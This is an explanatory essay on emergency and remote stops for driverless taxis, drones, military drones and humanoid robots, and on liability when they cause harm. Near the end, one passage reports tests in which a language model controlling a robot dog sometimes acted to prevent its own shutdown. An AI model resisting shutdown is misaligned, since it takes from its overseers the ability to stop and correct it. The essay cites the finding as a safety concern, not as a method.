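At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports that Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis were blocking roads. The taxis had stopped across the city. According to TechNode, some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and other vehicles rear-ended several of them.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. A journey that normally takes about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the passing traffic. The Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026) adds that the car eventually drove itself to the edge of the road, and that he did not get away until about 11 pm, when police and an Apollo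 Go driver reached him.

The police said that several cars had stopped in the road and could not move, and that a preliminary assessment pointed to a system failure. They said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, but did not say how many cars had stopped. The figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Estimates in later reports range from about 80 to 200.

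"System failure" is a vague explanation, and others were more specific. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, it played a recorded message that gave a "network issue" as the cause, and customer service staff told passengers the same. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the simultaneous stops suggested a breakdown in communication with Baidu's backend rather than a fault in the driving software. Industry insiders quoted by HK01 suspected that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. None of them claimed to have seen the cars' records.

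A conflicting account appeared a few weeks later. Carscoops (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop where they were and collect data. The Taiwanese site NOWnews (2026), which credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters, presents this as a preliminary finding of the official investigation and says the final report was due by the end of May.

These explanations point to different faults. If the cars stopped in fast lanes because they lost contact with the backend, they depended on it too much. If engineers ordered them to stop, the link was working and the cars followed the order too readily. Lu's car later moved to the edge of the road by itself, so it was able to drive at least by then. In either case, the cars should have looked for a safer place before stopping, but better mobile coverage would help only if they had lost contact.

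City officials promised on 2 April to publish their findings. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. On 5 September, the Chinese site FintecDaily (2026) wrote that Apollo Go had still not explained the failure or what it had changed. Baidu's competitors also use remote support and backend systems, so they could have learned from the findings.

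### Permits stopped, then a national standard

In April, before the authorities had given any explanation, central government agencies met city officials and called for a full safety review, and China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Existing services could continue, except for Baidu's in Wuhan.

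The review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually. In early August, Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three districts of Wuhan, according to the Chinese portal ifeng (2026). FintecDaily reports that the service returned on a small scale, mostly on simpler suburban roads, and that users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

On 30 July, China approved GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving at levels 3 and 4. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to a summary by the state broadcaster, CCTV News (2026), the software must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and the standard specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Independent laboratories will test cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

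One requirement addresses the problem in Wuhan. According to ifeng's article on the hundredth day after the outage, the draft sent for approval in June required a car to control itself sensibly with its onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

Work on the standard began in 2025, before the outage, so it is not entirely a response to it. In February 2026, several weeks before the cars stopped, Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) described draft rules for when a driver ignores a request to take over. The system would have to be able to move the car out of the way of traffic before stopping it. The Wuhan outage showed why a similar requirement makes sense when a car cannot reach its remote operator or a server.

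A test that disconnects one car at a time could miss problems that arise when many cars lose their connection at once. One car pulling over is a minor nuisance, but if a hundred do so together, some will find the roadside full. Companies can reduce this risk by dividing a fleet between separate backend systems, so that a single failure stops only some of the cars.

### The helicopter that kept flying

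An aircraft can't pull over, so aviation has relied on planned routes. Before a flight, the operator of a large drone loads a lost-link procedure. If the connection drops, the drone typically flies to a point away from people and other aircraft, circles there while the equipment tries to reconnect, and then returns or lands at a chosen site. Its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control, can broadcast the code 7400 to signal that the link is lost. Controllers who know the planned route can keep other aircraft away from it.

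This works only if the drone follows the plan. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from a naval air station in Maryland. Its lost-link procedure should have returned it to the airfield, but it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators then regained control and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault that had stopped the helicopter from following the procedure.

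A fault in a lost-link procedure can stay hidden through hundreds of normal flights, because the procedure may not run until the link is actually lost. Engineers can find such faults earlier by cutting the link on purpose, first in simulation and then over empty ground. They also need a plan for a drone that fails to follow its procedure. In September 2009, a US Air Force Reaper drone stopped responding over Afghanistan and headed for the border. The Air Force had few options left, and a fighter pilot shot the drone down.

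Small consumer drones usually have a function that flies them back to their take-off point if the connection is lost. It depends on satellite positioning, so interference that blocks both the radio link and the satellite signals can leave the drone unable to find its way back.

### When an enemy cuts the link

In the cases so far, the link failed by accident, but in a war the enemy cuts it deliberately, when the operator most needs it. Having the drone return or wait is then unsatisfactory, because the enemy could use a radio transmitter to defeat every drone that did so.

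Heavy jamming in Ukraine has pushed drone makers towards two solutions. One is to replace the radio with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator can see the picture and steer until the end, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. The other is to have the operator select a target and let on-board software keep the drone on course towards it during the final approach if the link fails.

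The difference matters greatly for human oversight because fibre restores the link and leaves the decision with a person, while on-board guidance makes the link unnecessary for at least the last part of the flight.

An armed drone that loses its link is still dangerous, which is the argument for on-board guidance. If the link fails close to the target, a drone without guidance may crash into whatever is nearby, whereas one that can follow the target its operator chose is more likely to hit only that target. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Wartime figures are hard to check, but even a much smaller gain would mean fewer drones flying out of control. A country under attack can also fairly object that if a rule required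 a constant link, the invader could use jamming to stop it from defending itself.

The case against letting a drone finish an attack after it loses the link is that the operator can no longer call it off. A soldier may surrender after the operator has selected him, or a family may walk up to the vehicle that the drone is following. People can misjudge such scenes too, especially when the picture is poor, but they can recognise a reason to stop that nobody programmed in advance. Where jamming is constant, an exception that lets drones continue without a link also covers most flights.

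I find the argument for independence convincing only while the drone is pursuing a target that a person has already chosen. If it loses sight of that target and its software looks for a similar one, the software is choosing the target instead of carrying out a person's decision. Going from following a target to finding a new one may take little extra engineering, since both rely on recognising objects in a picture. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from a drone's appearance whether it can choose a new target.

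US policy sets nearly the same limit. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, distinguishes weapons that select and engage targets by themselves from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Designers must ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform does not choose new targets when communications are degraded or lost. It may still engage individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an authorised operator selected beforehand.

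This design rule covers only one class of weapon. The directive also allows autonomous weapons, though most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Its reference to target groups is also open to interpretation. An operator who selects "the vehicles in that column" leaves more of the decision to the software than one who selects three particular vehicles. Under another provision, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commanders intended must either end the attack or get further input from an operator, so if the link is down it must end the attack.

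International law has no equivalent. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its group of government experts has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference, which was scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a result.

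Most governments want faster progress. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons that called for further consultations in New York. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but states had not done so when the review conference was due to open. Even if states agree to negotiate a treaty, it would bind only those that join, and the countries that develop the most advanced weapons could stay out.

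### When the maker's servers go dark

A home robot can lose its connection for good if the company behind it runs out of money. In 2019, Jibo, a small social robot that cost about $900, told its owners that its servers would soon shut down and that it would lose many of its functions. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing. Its $799 robot, Moxie, talked with children using language models in the cloud, so parents would have to explain why it would stop talking. Embodied later offered software that let technically minded owners run a replacement server at home.

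Nothing was wrong with these robots' motors or batteries, but the machines depended on someone else continuing to pay monthly bills. A robot with more of its software on board keeps more of its functions when the connection is lost. When the cloud service for Neato's robot vacuum cleaners ended, owners lost the app and its schedules, but they could still start a cleaning by pressing a button on the machine.

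For a robot that handles objects, the right response also depends on what it was doing when the connection failed. Suppose a control model in a data centre sends a humanoid one second of arm movements at a time. If the connection fails halfway through, the arm has half a second of instructions left. After that, it can stop or switch to a simpler onboard routine that lowers whatever it is holding. Stopping is fine if the arm was reaching for a cup, but if it was tipping a kettle, the onboard routine needs to be able to set the kettle upright.

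Some developers avoid this by putting the control model on the robot. In February 2025, the Californian humanoid maker Figure announced Helix, a control model that runs entirely on the robot's own processors. One part has seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A second part, with 80 million parameters, sets the movements 200 times a second. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version of its robot model that works without a network connection.

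A data centre can run larger models than a robot's processor and battery can support. Helix suggests a compromise for robots that need more computing power than they can carry. The small, fast part of the model could stay on board while the larger part runs elsewhere. If the link failed, the robot could still finish a movement and put things down, but it could not understand a new request. Ferrell and Sheridan chose much the same division in 1967.

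Even a robot that runs entirely on its own processors may need its maker for security updates or a periodic licence check. Buyers can test part of this dependence by switching off the Wi-Fi halfway through a chore. A licence check that fails a year later is harder to foresee, so makers should state how long the robot will work without contacting them and which functions will remain if the company closes.

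## Whether a remote stop makes the machine safe

A remote stop makes a robot safe only if the command takes effect and the robot is less dangerous stopped than moving. The command may not take effect if the radio link fails. The ability to keep working without a connection is useful, but it means the robot may keep moving when nobody can stop it remotely. Stopping may not reduce the danger if the robot could fall or is in traffic.

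### What the red button has to do

Factories had rules for emergency stops long before robots were used outside them. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must always be available and must override every other command, but it must not block other protection, such as a means of releasing a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, because someone may still have an arm inside.

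Under the same standard, the stop must not create additional hazards, and a person must be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. This suits a conveyor belt, because stopping it is almost always better than letting it run. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the rollers can hit the button without thinking. ISO also treats the emergency stop only as an addition to guards and other safeguards, so a company can't make up for a robot that fails to detect people by giving an operator a stop button.

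A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, and the motor maker JVL reproduces the definitions in one of its manuals. The examples below describe a robot arm holding a crate.

| Category | How the machine stops | The arm with the crate | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Sags or drops unless brakes hold it | Yes |
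| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then power goes off | Slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and power stays on | The motors hold the crate in the air | No |

According to JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is useful for an ordinary pause, but it leaves the motors powered, so a faulty controller could restart them while someone is reaching into the machine.

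Category 0 works even if the controller has failed completely, but nothing then controls how the machine comes to rest. It can also be slower. A heavy saw blade without a brake may spin for a minute after the power goes off, while the motor could have stopped it in a few seconds. Category 1 uses the motor to stop the machine, but needs the controller to keep working for those few seconds.

### Permission to keep moving

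A wired emergency stop normally works by breaking a circuit, so the machine stops if someone presses the button or the cable is cut. A radio link has no such circuit. If an operator sends a "stop" message to a robot that has just driven behind a steel rack, the message may never arrive, in which case the robot will keep going.

Engineers solve this by letting the machine run only while it receives a heartbeat from the operator's control unit. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 62745, 2017) sets out the rules for such wireless controls. It distinguishes an active stop, in which the unit transmits a stop command, from a passive stop, in which the machine stops because it has received no valid signal. A flat battery, interference or an operator walking out of range can cause a passive stop. An active stop is faster because the machine doesn't have to wait to confirm that the signal has gone, and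 the passive stop takes over if the command is lost.

The manufacturer declares how long the machine may wait before it begins to brake, based on a risk assessment. IEC 62745 recommends no more than half a second. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 0.75 metres in that time. If it then slowed by 1.5 metres per second every second, it would need another 0.75 metres to stop, or 1.5 metres in all. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, the total would fall to 1.05 metres. At road speeds, the same limit gives much less protection.

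The time limit applies to the gap between permission signals, not to their age. Suppose a signal takes a quarter of a second to reach the robot. When the operator releases the switch, the last signal is still on its way, and the robot starts its half-second wait only after receiving it. The robot therefore travels for three quarters of a second, or 1.1 metres, before braking. If signals arrive steadily but ten seconds late, the time limit never runs out while the operator holds the switch. A machine on a long-distance link therefore needs timestamps on its permission signals as well as on its commands.

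The receiver must also reject garbled messages, or it might accept noise as permission to operate. One way to satisfy the IEC standard is to show that, on a channel that corrupts one bit in a thousand, fewer than one message in 100 million would contain an undetected error. At 20 messages a second, that limit still allows one undetected error about every 58 days, so for safety functions the standard also limits undetected errors per hour. No single fault in the equipment may disable a safety-related stop.

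The machine must not start moving again just because the signal returns. An operator who was pushing the joystick forward when the signal dropped may still be pushing it when the signal returns, and somebody may have stepped in front of the robot in the meantime. IEC requires a deliberate action before hazardous movement resumes, such as releasing the joystick and pushing it again. The machine must first receive a message that contains permission but no movement command.

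Stopping a robot whenever it loses its signal for more than half a second causes many needless stops. Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots, and each loses its signal for that long once an hour. That makes 400 stops in an eight-hour shift. If someone needs a minute to check and restart each robot, the stops take nearly seven hours of work. The people who restart the robots may also give up checking whether the floor is clear, which would make the stops themselves dangerous.

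A permission signal is also limited evidence that the operator is paying attention. If the workstation sends the signal automatically, it shows only that the computer is switched on. A switch that the operator has to keep pressed is better evidence, and it works well for a crane with one operator. But nobody can hold down 11 switches for 11 delivery robots, so a permission signal shows less about human attention as the number of machines per person grows.

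IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition of IEC 62745, does not allow a machine's only emergency stop to be wireless. This makes sense, because the remote control could be in a locked office when a visitor needs to stop the machine. The draft also reserves a red button on a yellow background for an emergency stop that works at all times. A wireless stop that works only while its remote is controlling the machine may have a red button but not the yellow background, so that nobody relies on it by mistake.

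### The energy in a fall

Permission signals ensure that the machine will stop, which is a problem if stopping is dangerous. For example, a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it falls if its power goes off.

Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, notes that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds. One of them is 4NE1, a 176-pound (80-kilogram) model from the German company Neura Robotics. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the paper that such a robot "can fall over and crush you". An 80-kilogram robot walking at one metre per second has about 40 joules of kinetic energy. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 80 centimetres releases about 630 joules. Cutting the power to stop a slow walk could therefore cause a fall that releases almost 16 times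 the robot's kinetic energy while walking.

Having the robot stand still and keep balancing would not count as an emergency stop under IEC 60204-1, because the motors stay powered, which makes it a category 2 stop. The robot could instead crouch or sit down and then switch off, which would be a category 1 stop. This requires working joints, sensors and balancing software, and a fault in one of them, such as a broken knee, may be the reason someone pressed the button.

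Neura's founder, David Reger, said 4NE1 first tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This releases as much energy as toppling over, but more of it stays within the robot's footprint. Mint reports no independent test of the controlled collapse. Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem of falling by mounting the arms on a wheeled base that holds the heavy battery and electronics. At an auto-parts factory, humanoids made by Agility, an American company, work inside a Plexiglas enclosure that keeps people out of reach. Humanoid makers told Mint they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots, though few of the robots work close to people yet.

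Existing safety standards for industrial robots don't deal with balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, circulated through ISO, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, and those for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, said they aim to publish it around May 2028.

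By June 2026 a committee was reviewing a draft safety standard. The summary in ISO's *Robotics* defines the robots it covers by what happens when they have no power, not by their number of legs, so it includes self-balancing robots on two wheels. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a supplier that takes part in the work, explains that the committee wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This is reasonable while designs are still changing, but buyers will have to wait for tests that measure whether a particular robot may fall over when stopped.

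The draft applies only in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. For both reasons, it would not cover a balancing robot that an operator steers around someone's home. Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, whose revised edition was in the final approval stage in June 2026.

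Stopping can make other machines dangerous too. A drone that cuts its motors 30 metres up hits the ground at up to 24 metres per second, or 54 mph. Cutting them may still be right if the drone is over an empty field and heading for an airport. A stopped driverless car can block an ambulance, and the cars that stopped in fast lanes in Wuhan were obstacles to everyone behind them. ISO 13850 excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Many mobile robots are harder to classify because stopping reduces the risk at one moment and increases it at the next.

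### A dance beside the hotpot

In March 2026 a humanoid robot began a dance routine near diners at a Haidilao hotpot restaurant in Cupertino, California. It struck a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying. Staff tried to restrain it, but it carried on for about another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. Nobody was injured.

Haidilao said the robot had not malfunctioned. It said staff had moved the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, which left it too little room. If so, the robot needed to be stopped even though it was working as programmed, so a system that stops a robot only when it detects a fault would not have helped.

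Jacobs writes in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that one employee held on to the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. Viewers asked why the robot didn't have a big red button on its back. The videos don't show whether it had another stop control that the staff overlooked. But an app alone would not meet ISO 13850, which requires a single action to trigger the stop, because the user has to unlock a phone, open the app and find the right screen. The phone's battery may also be dead.

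A button on the robot's back can also be hard to get to, because the person who needs it may be standing in front of the robot and have to reach around its moving arms. A second button on the wall or on a waiter's belt would solve that, as long as pressing it does not make the robot fall onto the table.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which also hit her. According to Luu, who went through the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the case, the taxi stopped, then started moving again with the woman stuck underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She was injured but survived.

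The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. A car that stays in traffic after a collision can cause another collision, so Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over in many cases and stay where they were in others. According to the company's recall filing, published by NHTSA, the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise says the car misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision, and so pulled forward.

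Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found three errors behind this decision. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car would have made an emergency stop without these errors. Exponent also found that one of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of them.

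The car had therefore already stopped, and it moved again because its software had misread the scene. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, but after a collision with a person, the software has to determine whether to move when it is least likely to have correctly identified what is around the car.

A remote operator could hardly have intervened in time. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the car reached about 7 mph during the manoeuvre. If it sped up and slowed down evenly, it covered the 20 feet in about four seconds. Even if an operator had already been watching, understood the danger at once and needed only a second and a half to stop the car, it would still have dragged her a metre or two. An agent who had to wait for an alert would probably have been too late.

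The factory rule would have worked better here. Under ISO 13850, a machine stays stopped after an emergency stop until a person resets it. If Cruise had applied this rule to any collision that might involve a pedestrian, the car would have stayed still until somebody checked the cameras or looked underneath. Cars would sometimes block a lane after hitting a plastic bag. That delay seems worth accepting to avoid the irreversible harm of dragging a person, because a remote agent can identify a bag and release the car in seconds.

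According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October because of the risk and filed a recall on 7 November. Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a similar collision that risked serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it covers the lower figure in about two and a half weeks and the higher one in about six months. A fault that a company might never see in testing can therefore happen regularly once its fleet is large.

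### Who gets to press it

In a factory, anyone nearby can press the emergency stop, because the company controls who comes in. A street is full of strangers, some of whom will see a danger before anybody else. A passer-by might have seen the woman under the Cruise car when its software failed to detect her, but there was no emergency stop for them to press.

Other strangers would misuse such a control. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo there and pestered the woman inside, who could not drive away. A stop button on the outside of a taxi would have made it even easier to trap her. Misuse would matter less on a pavement robot that carries groceries at walking pace, because a prank would at worst delay a delivery.

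Passengers have a better claim to a stop because the car is carrying them, but an immediate stop on a freeway could kill the passenger who asked for it. Waymo's passengers can tell the car to pull over, leaving the software to find a suitable place. This is right for someone who feels ill or has seen smoke, but it wouldn't help a passenger who sees a cyclist the car has missed, because the car would need to brake at once. The passenger may also be wrong about what the car has detected.

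A remote operator may not be watching when danger arises. Police officers have the authority to stop traffic and often stand beside a driverless car, but they have lacked a quick way to reach somebody who can move it. During the San Francisco blackout, emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

California tried to fix this with Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024. Its main requirements took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies with driverless cars on public roads must staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Each car must have a two-way voice device so that an official next to it can talk to a remote operator. The law also lets police formally notify a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

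Its most far-reaching tool is the emergency geofence, a virtual boundary around an area such as a fire scene. When an official sends one, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This is better than a simple stop command, which would leave the cars stopped among the fire engines. But a car travelling at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it may enter the area before the order reaches it. A car already inside and surrounded by hoses may have no way out.

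A police officer issues the order and the company carries it out, so the law doesn't give the police direct control of the cars. This avoids putting a means of control over thousands of cars in every patrol car, but it makes the system only as reliable as the company's staff and servers are when they are under the most strain.

### The European supervisor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) includes provisions on remote stopping. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date the EU corrected from 14 January in the original text. It covers mobile machines such as autonomous tractors and warehouse vehicles, but not cars, which have their own approval rules.

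Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. This information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is moving and working, and alert them to dangerous situations. Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working.

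The restriction on starting is easy to justify, because someone who restarts a harvester without seeing the field might run over a person who has come to look at the machine. The restriction on stopping is odd, because read literally it would block the stop command if the video failed while the machine was moving, when the supervisor has a good reason to use it.

Another sentence in the regulation partly solves this by requiring that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. Supervision is then in effect a permission signal, so a tractor in a valley with poor mobile coverage would have to stand still, even if it could plough the field safely without anyone watching. Farmers will lose working hours because of this rule. It protects people best where the machine's own sensors are weak. The regulation does not limit how many machines one supervisor may watch.

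The regulation also requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers usually show that they meet such requirements by following a technical standard. The revised IEC 62745 could be that standard for wireless controls, but its European publication is planned for June 2027, five months after the regulation starts to apply.

### One command, every machine

A company that can stop its whole fleet with one command can respond quickly to a faulty software update. Someone who steals access to that command, or an employee who misuses it, could block a city's roads. If the order reached 1,000 cars at rush hour while 5% of them were in fast lanes or junctions, it would create 50 dangerous obstacles at once. According to one unconfirmed account, such an order from the company's engineers caused the Wuhan outage.

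Dividing the fleet between separate systems limits the effect of a server failure, and it also helps here if each group has its own keys. The company can also require two people to approve a stop for the whole fleet. A second approval takes time, so an operator should still be able to stop a single car without one.

Permission signals also let anyone who can jam the radio stop the machine without stealing a password. The IEC's draft second edition adds cybersecurity requirements and grades controls by how well they resist jamming and the replay of recorded messages. Better radios can make jamming harder, but a machine designed to stop whenever it loses the signal will still stop if someone blocks it.

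In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a serious flaw in several legged and humanoid robots already on sale from the Chinese maker Unitree. It let an attacker within wireless range take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The researchers said the company had stopped answering them months earlier. After they published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

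In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man who wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum had found he could access about 7,000 others, including their cameras. DJI said it had already identified the problem and had since fixed it. A vacuum cleaner can do little harm by moving, but the case shows that a single flaw in a maker's servers can expose every machine connected to them, including any emergency stop that relies on those servers.

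The software on board can also interfere with a stop. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported in 2026 that in tests a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown.

The traditional protection against all these threats is a stop circuit that bypasses the robot's control software. A button that physically disconnects the motors works even if the controller is faulty, hacked or not following commands. This is close to ideal for a wheeled robot on a level floor. A humanoid is harder to protect because it needs working software to sit down before the power goes off. It could have a second, much simpler controller that only lowers the body, with its own sensors and no internet connection.

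The industry may instead be moving toward closer links between safety and control systems. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who leads the company's robotics ecosystem, told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This could prevent stops that throw the robot off balance, but every connection between the two could also let a fault or an attacker reach the part that is supposed to stop the robot.

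## Who answers for harm

An emergency stop can fail or come too late, and a machine can hurt somebody before anyone tries to stop it. Five parties might then have to answer for the harm: the operator, who may have steered or advised the machine; the company that runs the fleet and hires the operator; the maker of the machine or its software; the network provider that carried the messages; and the owner, who may have bought the machine and let others run it. These roles can overlap. Waymo develops its own driving software and runs its taxis. A home humanoid belongs to a private customer, but its operator works for the maker.

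The simplest rule is that whoever controls the machine is responsible for what it does. This suits an ordinary car, where one person sees the road, decides what to do and presses the brake. When the operator is remote, a different party may do each of these things.

### Three versions of one crash

Suppose a driverless taxi is stuck behind a lorry unloading in a narrow street. The taxi pulls out to pass and hits an oncoming cyclist, breaking his leg.

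In the first version, an operator drives the taxi by direct remote control. The simple rule makes her responsible because she is in control, which is fair if she was reading a text message. But suppose congestion on the mobile network had delayed her picture by 0.8 seconds, and nothing on her screen warned her. With the taxi moving at 15 mph and the cyclist at 5 metres per second, the gap between them was about nine metres shorter than it looked. She had no control over the delay. The company could have installed a warning or set a lower speed limit, so it deserves most of the blame. The network provider deserves less, because mobile networks seldom guarantee a maximum delay, and the company knew that when it chose to use one.

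In the second version, the taxi stops behind the lorry and prompts a remote agent to confirm whether the oncoming lane is clear. She overlooks a cyclist in the shade of a tree and answers yes. The software checks the lane but also fails to detect him, and the taxi pulls out. Because the software controlled every movement, the agent bears no responsibility under the simple rule. Yet the taxi would have stayed where it was if she had said no, or if its sensors had detected the cyclist.

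Companies that use remote assistance tend to describe the software as the driver. In a letter published with Interiano's, Nuro calls its software "the only driver and operator of the vehicle" in driverless mode. A company that says this can't easily blame the remote agent after a crash, because it has already said that its software was driving.

In the third version, no operator is connected. The software classifies the lane as clear and pulls out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a similar case in Santa Monica, in which a car hit a child and the only remote agent mentioned became involved afterwards. The simple rule doesn't settle who is responsible here, because no person was in control and software can't pay damages or go to prison. The maker may have left a fault in the software, or the company may have postponed an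 update. But perhaps the cyclist's leg was broken without either of them being careless.

The third version changes if an operator should have been steering the robot but had gone to get coffee, because her mistake was that she wasn't controlling it.

Two changes would make the simple rule more useful. First, control should include decisions made long before the crash, such as how much delay to tolerate or how quickly agents have to answer. Second, compensation should not depend on blame. If the law makes the company pay for any harm its taxis cause, the cyclist gets the same money in all three versions, and the other parties can argue later about who was careless.

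### The nearest person takes the blame

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they could do little to prevent, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

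One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they switched off pumps that would have helped to cool it. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the tank they used to estimate it gave false readings. A relief valve had also jammed open, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

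A remote operator could easily become a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. She sees only what comes through the cameras and the link, and she may have joined seconds before the crash, but the company's log has her name next to the last command.

Elish begins the article with a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road at night. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was sitting in the driver's seat, so a poor remote connection played no part. The NTSB later found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that its software kept changing its classification of her and did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving,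 and had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

Vasquez was therefore the only one to face criminal punishment, although several of Uber's decisions had made the crash more likely. The NTSB nonetheless named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and poor assessment of risks among the contributing factors.

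This supports the main objection to protecting operators, that people take less care when they have nothing to lose. If the law had excused Vasquez because the software was also at fault, the next operator would have less reason to put the phone away. The objection is convincing when the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. It is much weaker for an agent whose picture didn't show the cyclist, because the threat of punishment can't help her see him. Fear of prosecution may also make operators hide their mistakes, which prevents others from learning from them.

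Employers can also encourage care without criminal prosecution. May Mobility turns a badly handled session into a training simulation, counsels the agent in private, and dismisses agents who don't improve. Aurora investigates the cause of each error and may change its tools or procedures as a result. Managers also need a reason to take care. If only the operator is punished, the people who decided that one employee per car was enough have less reason to reconsider.

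### When nobody deserves the blame

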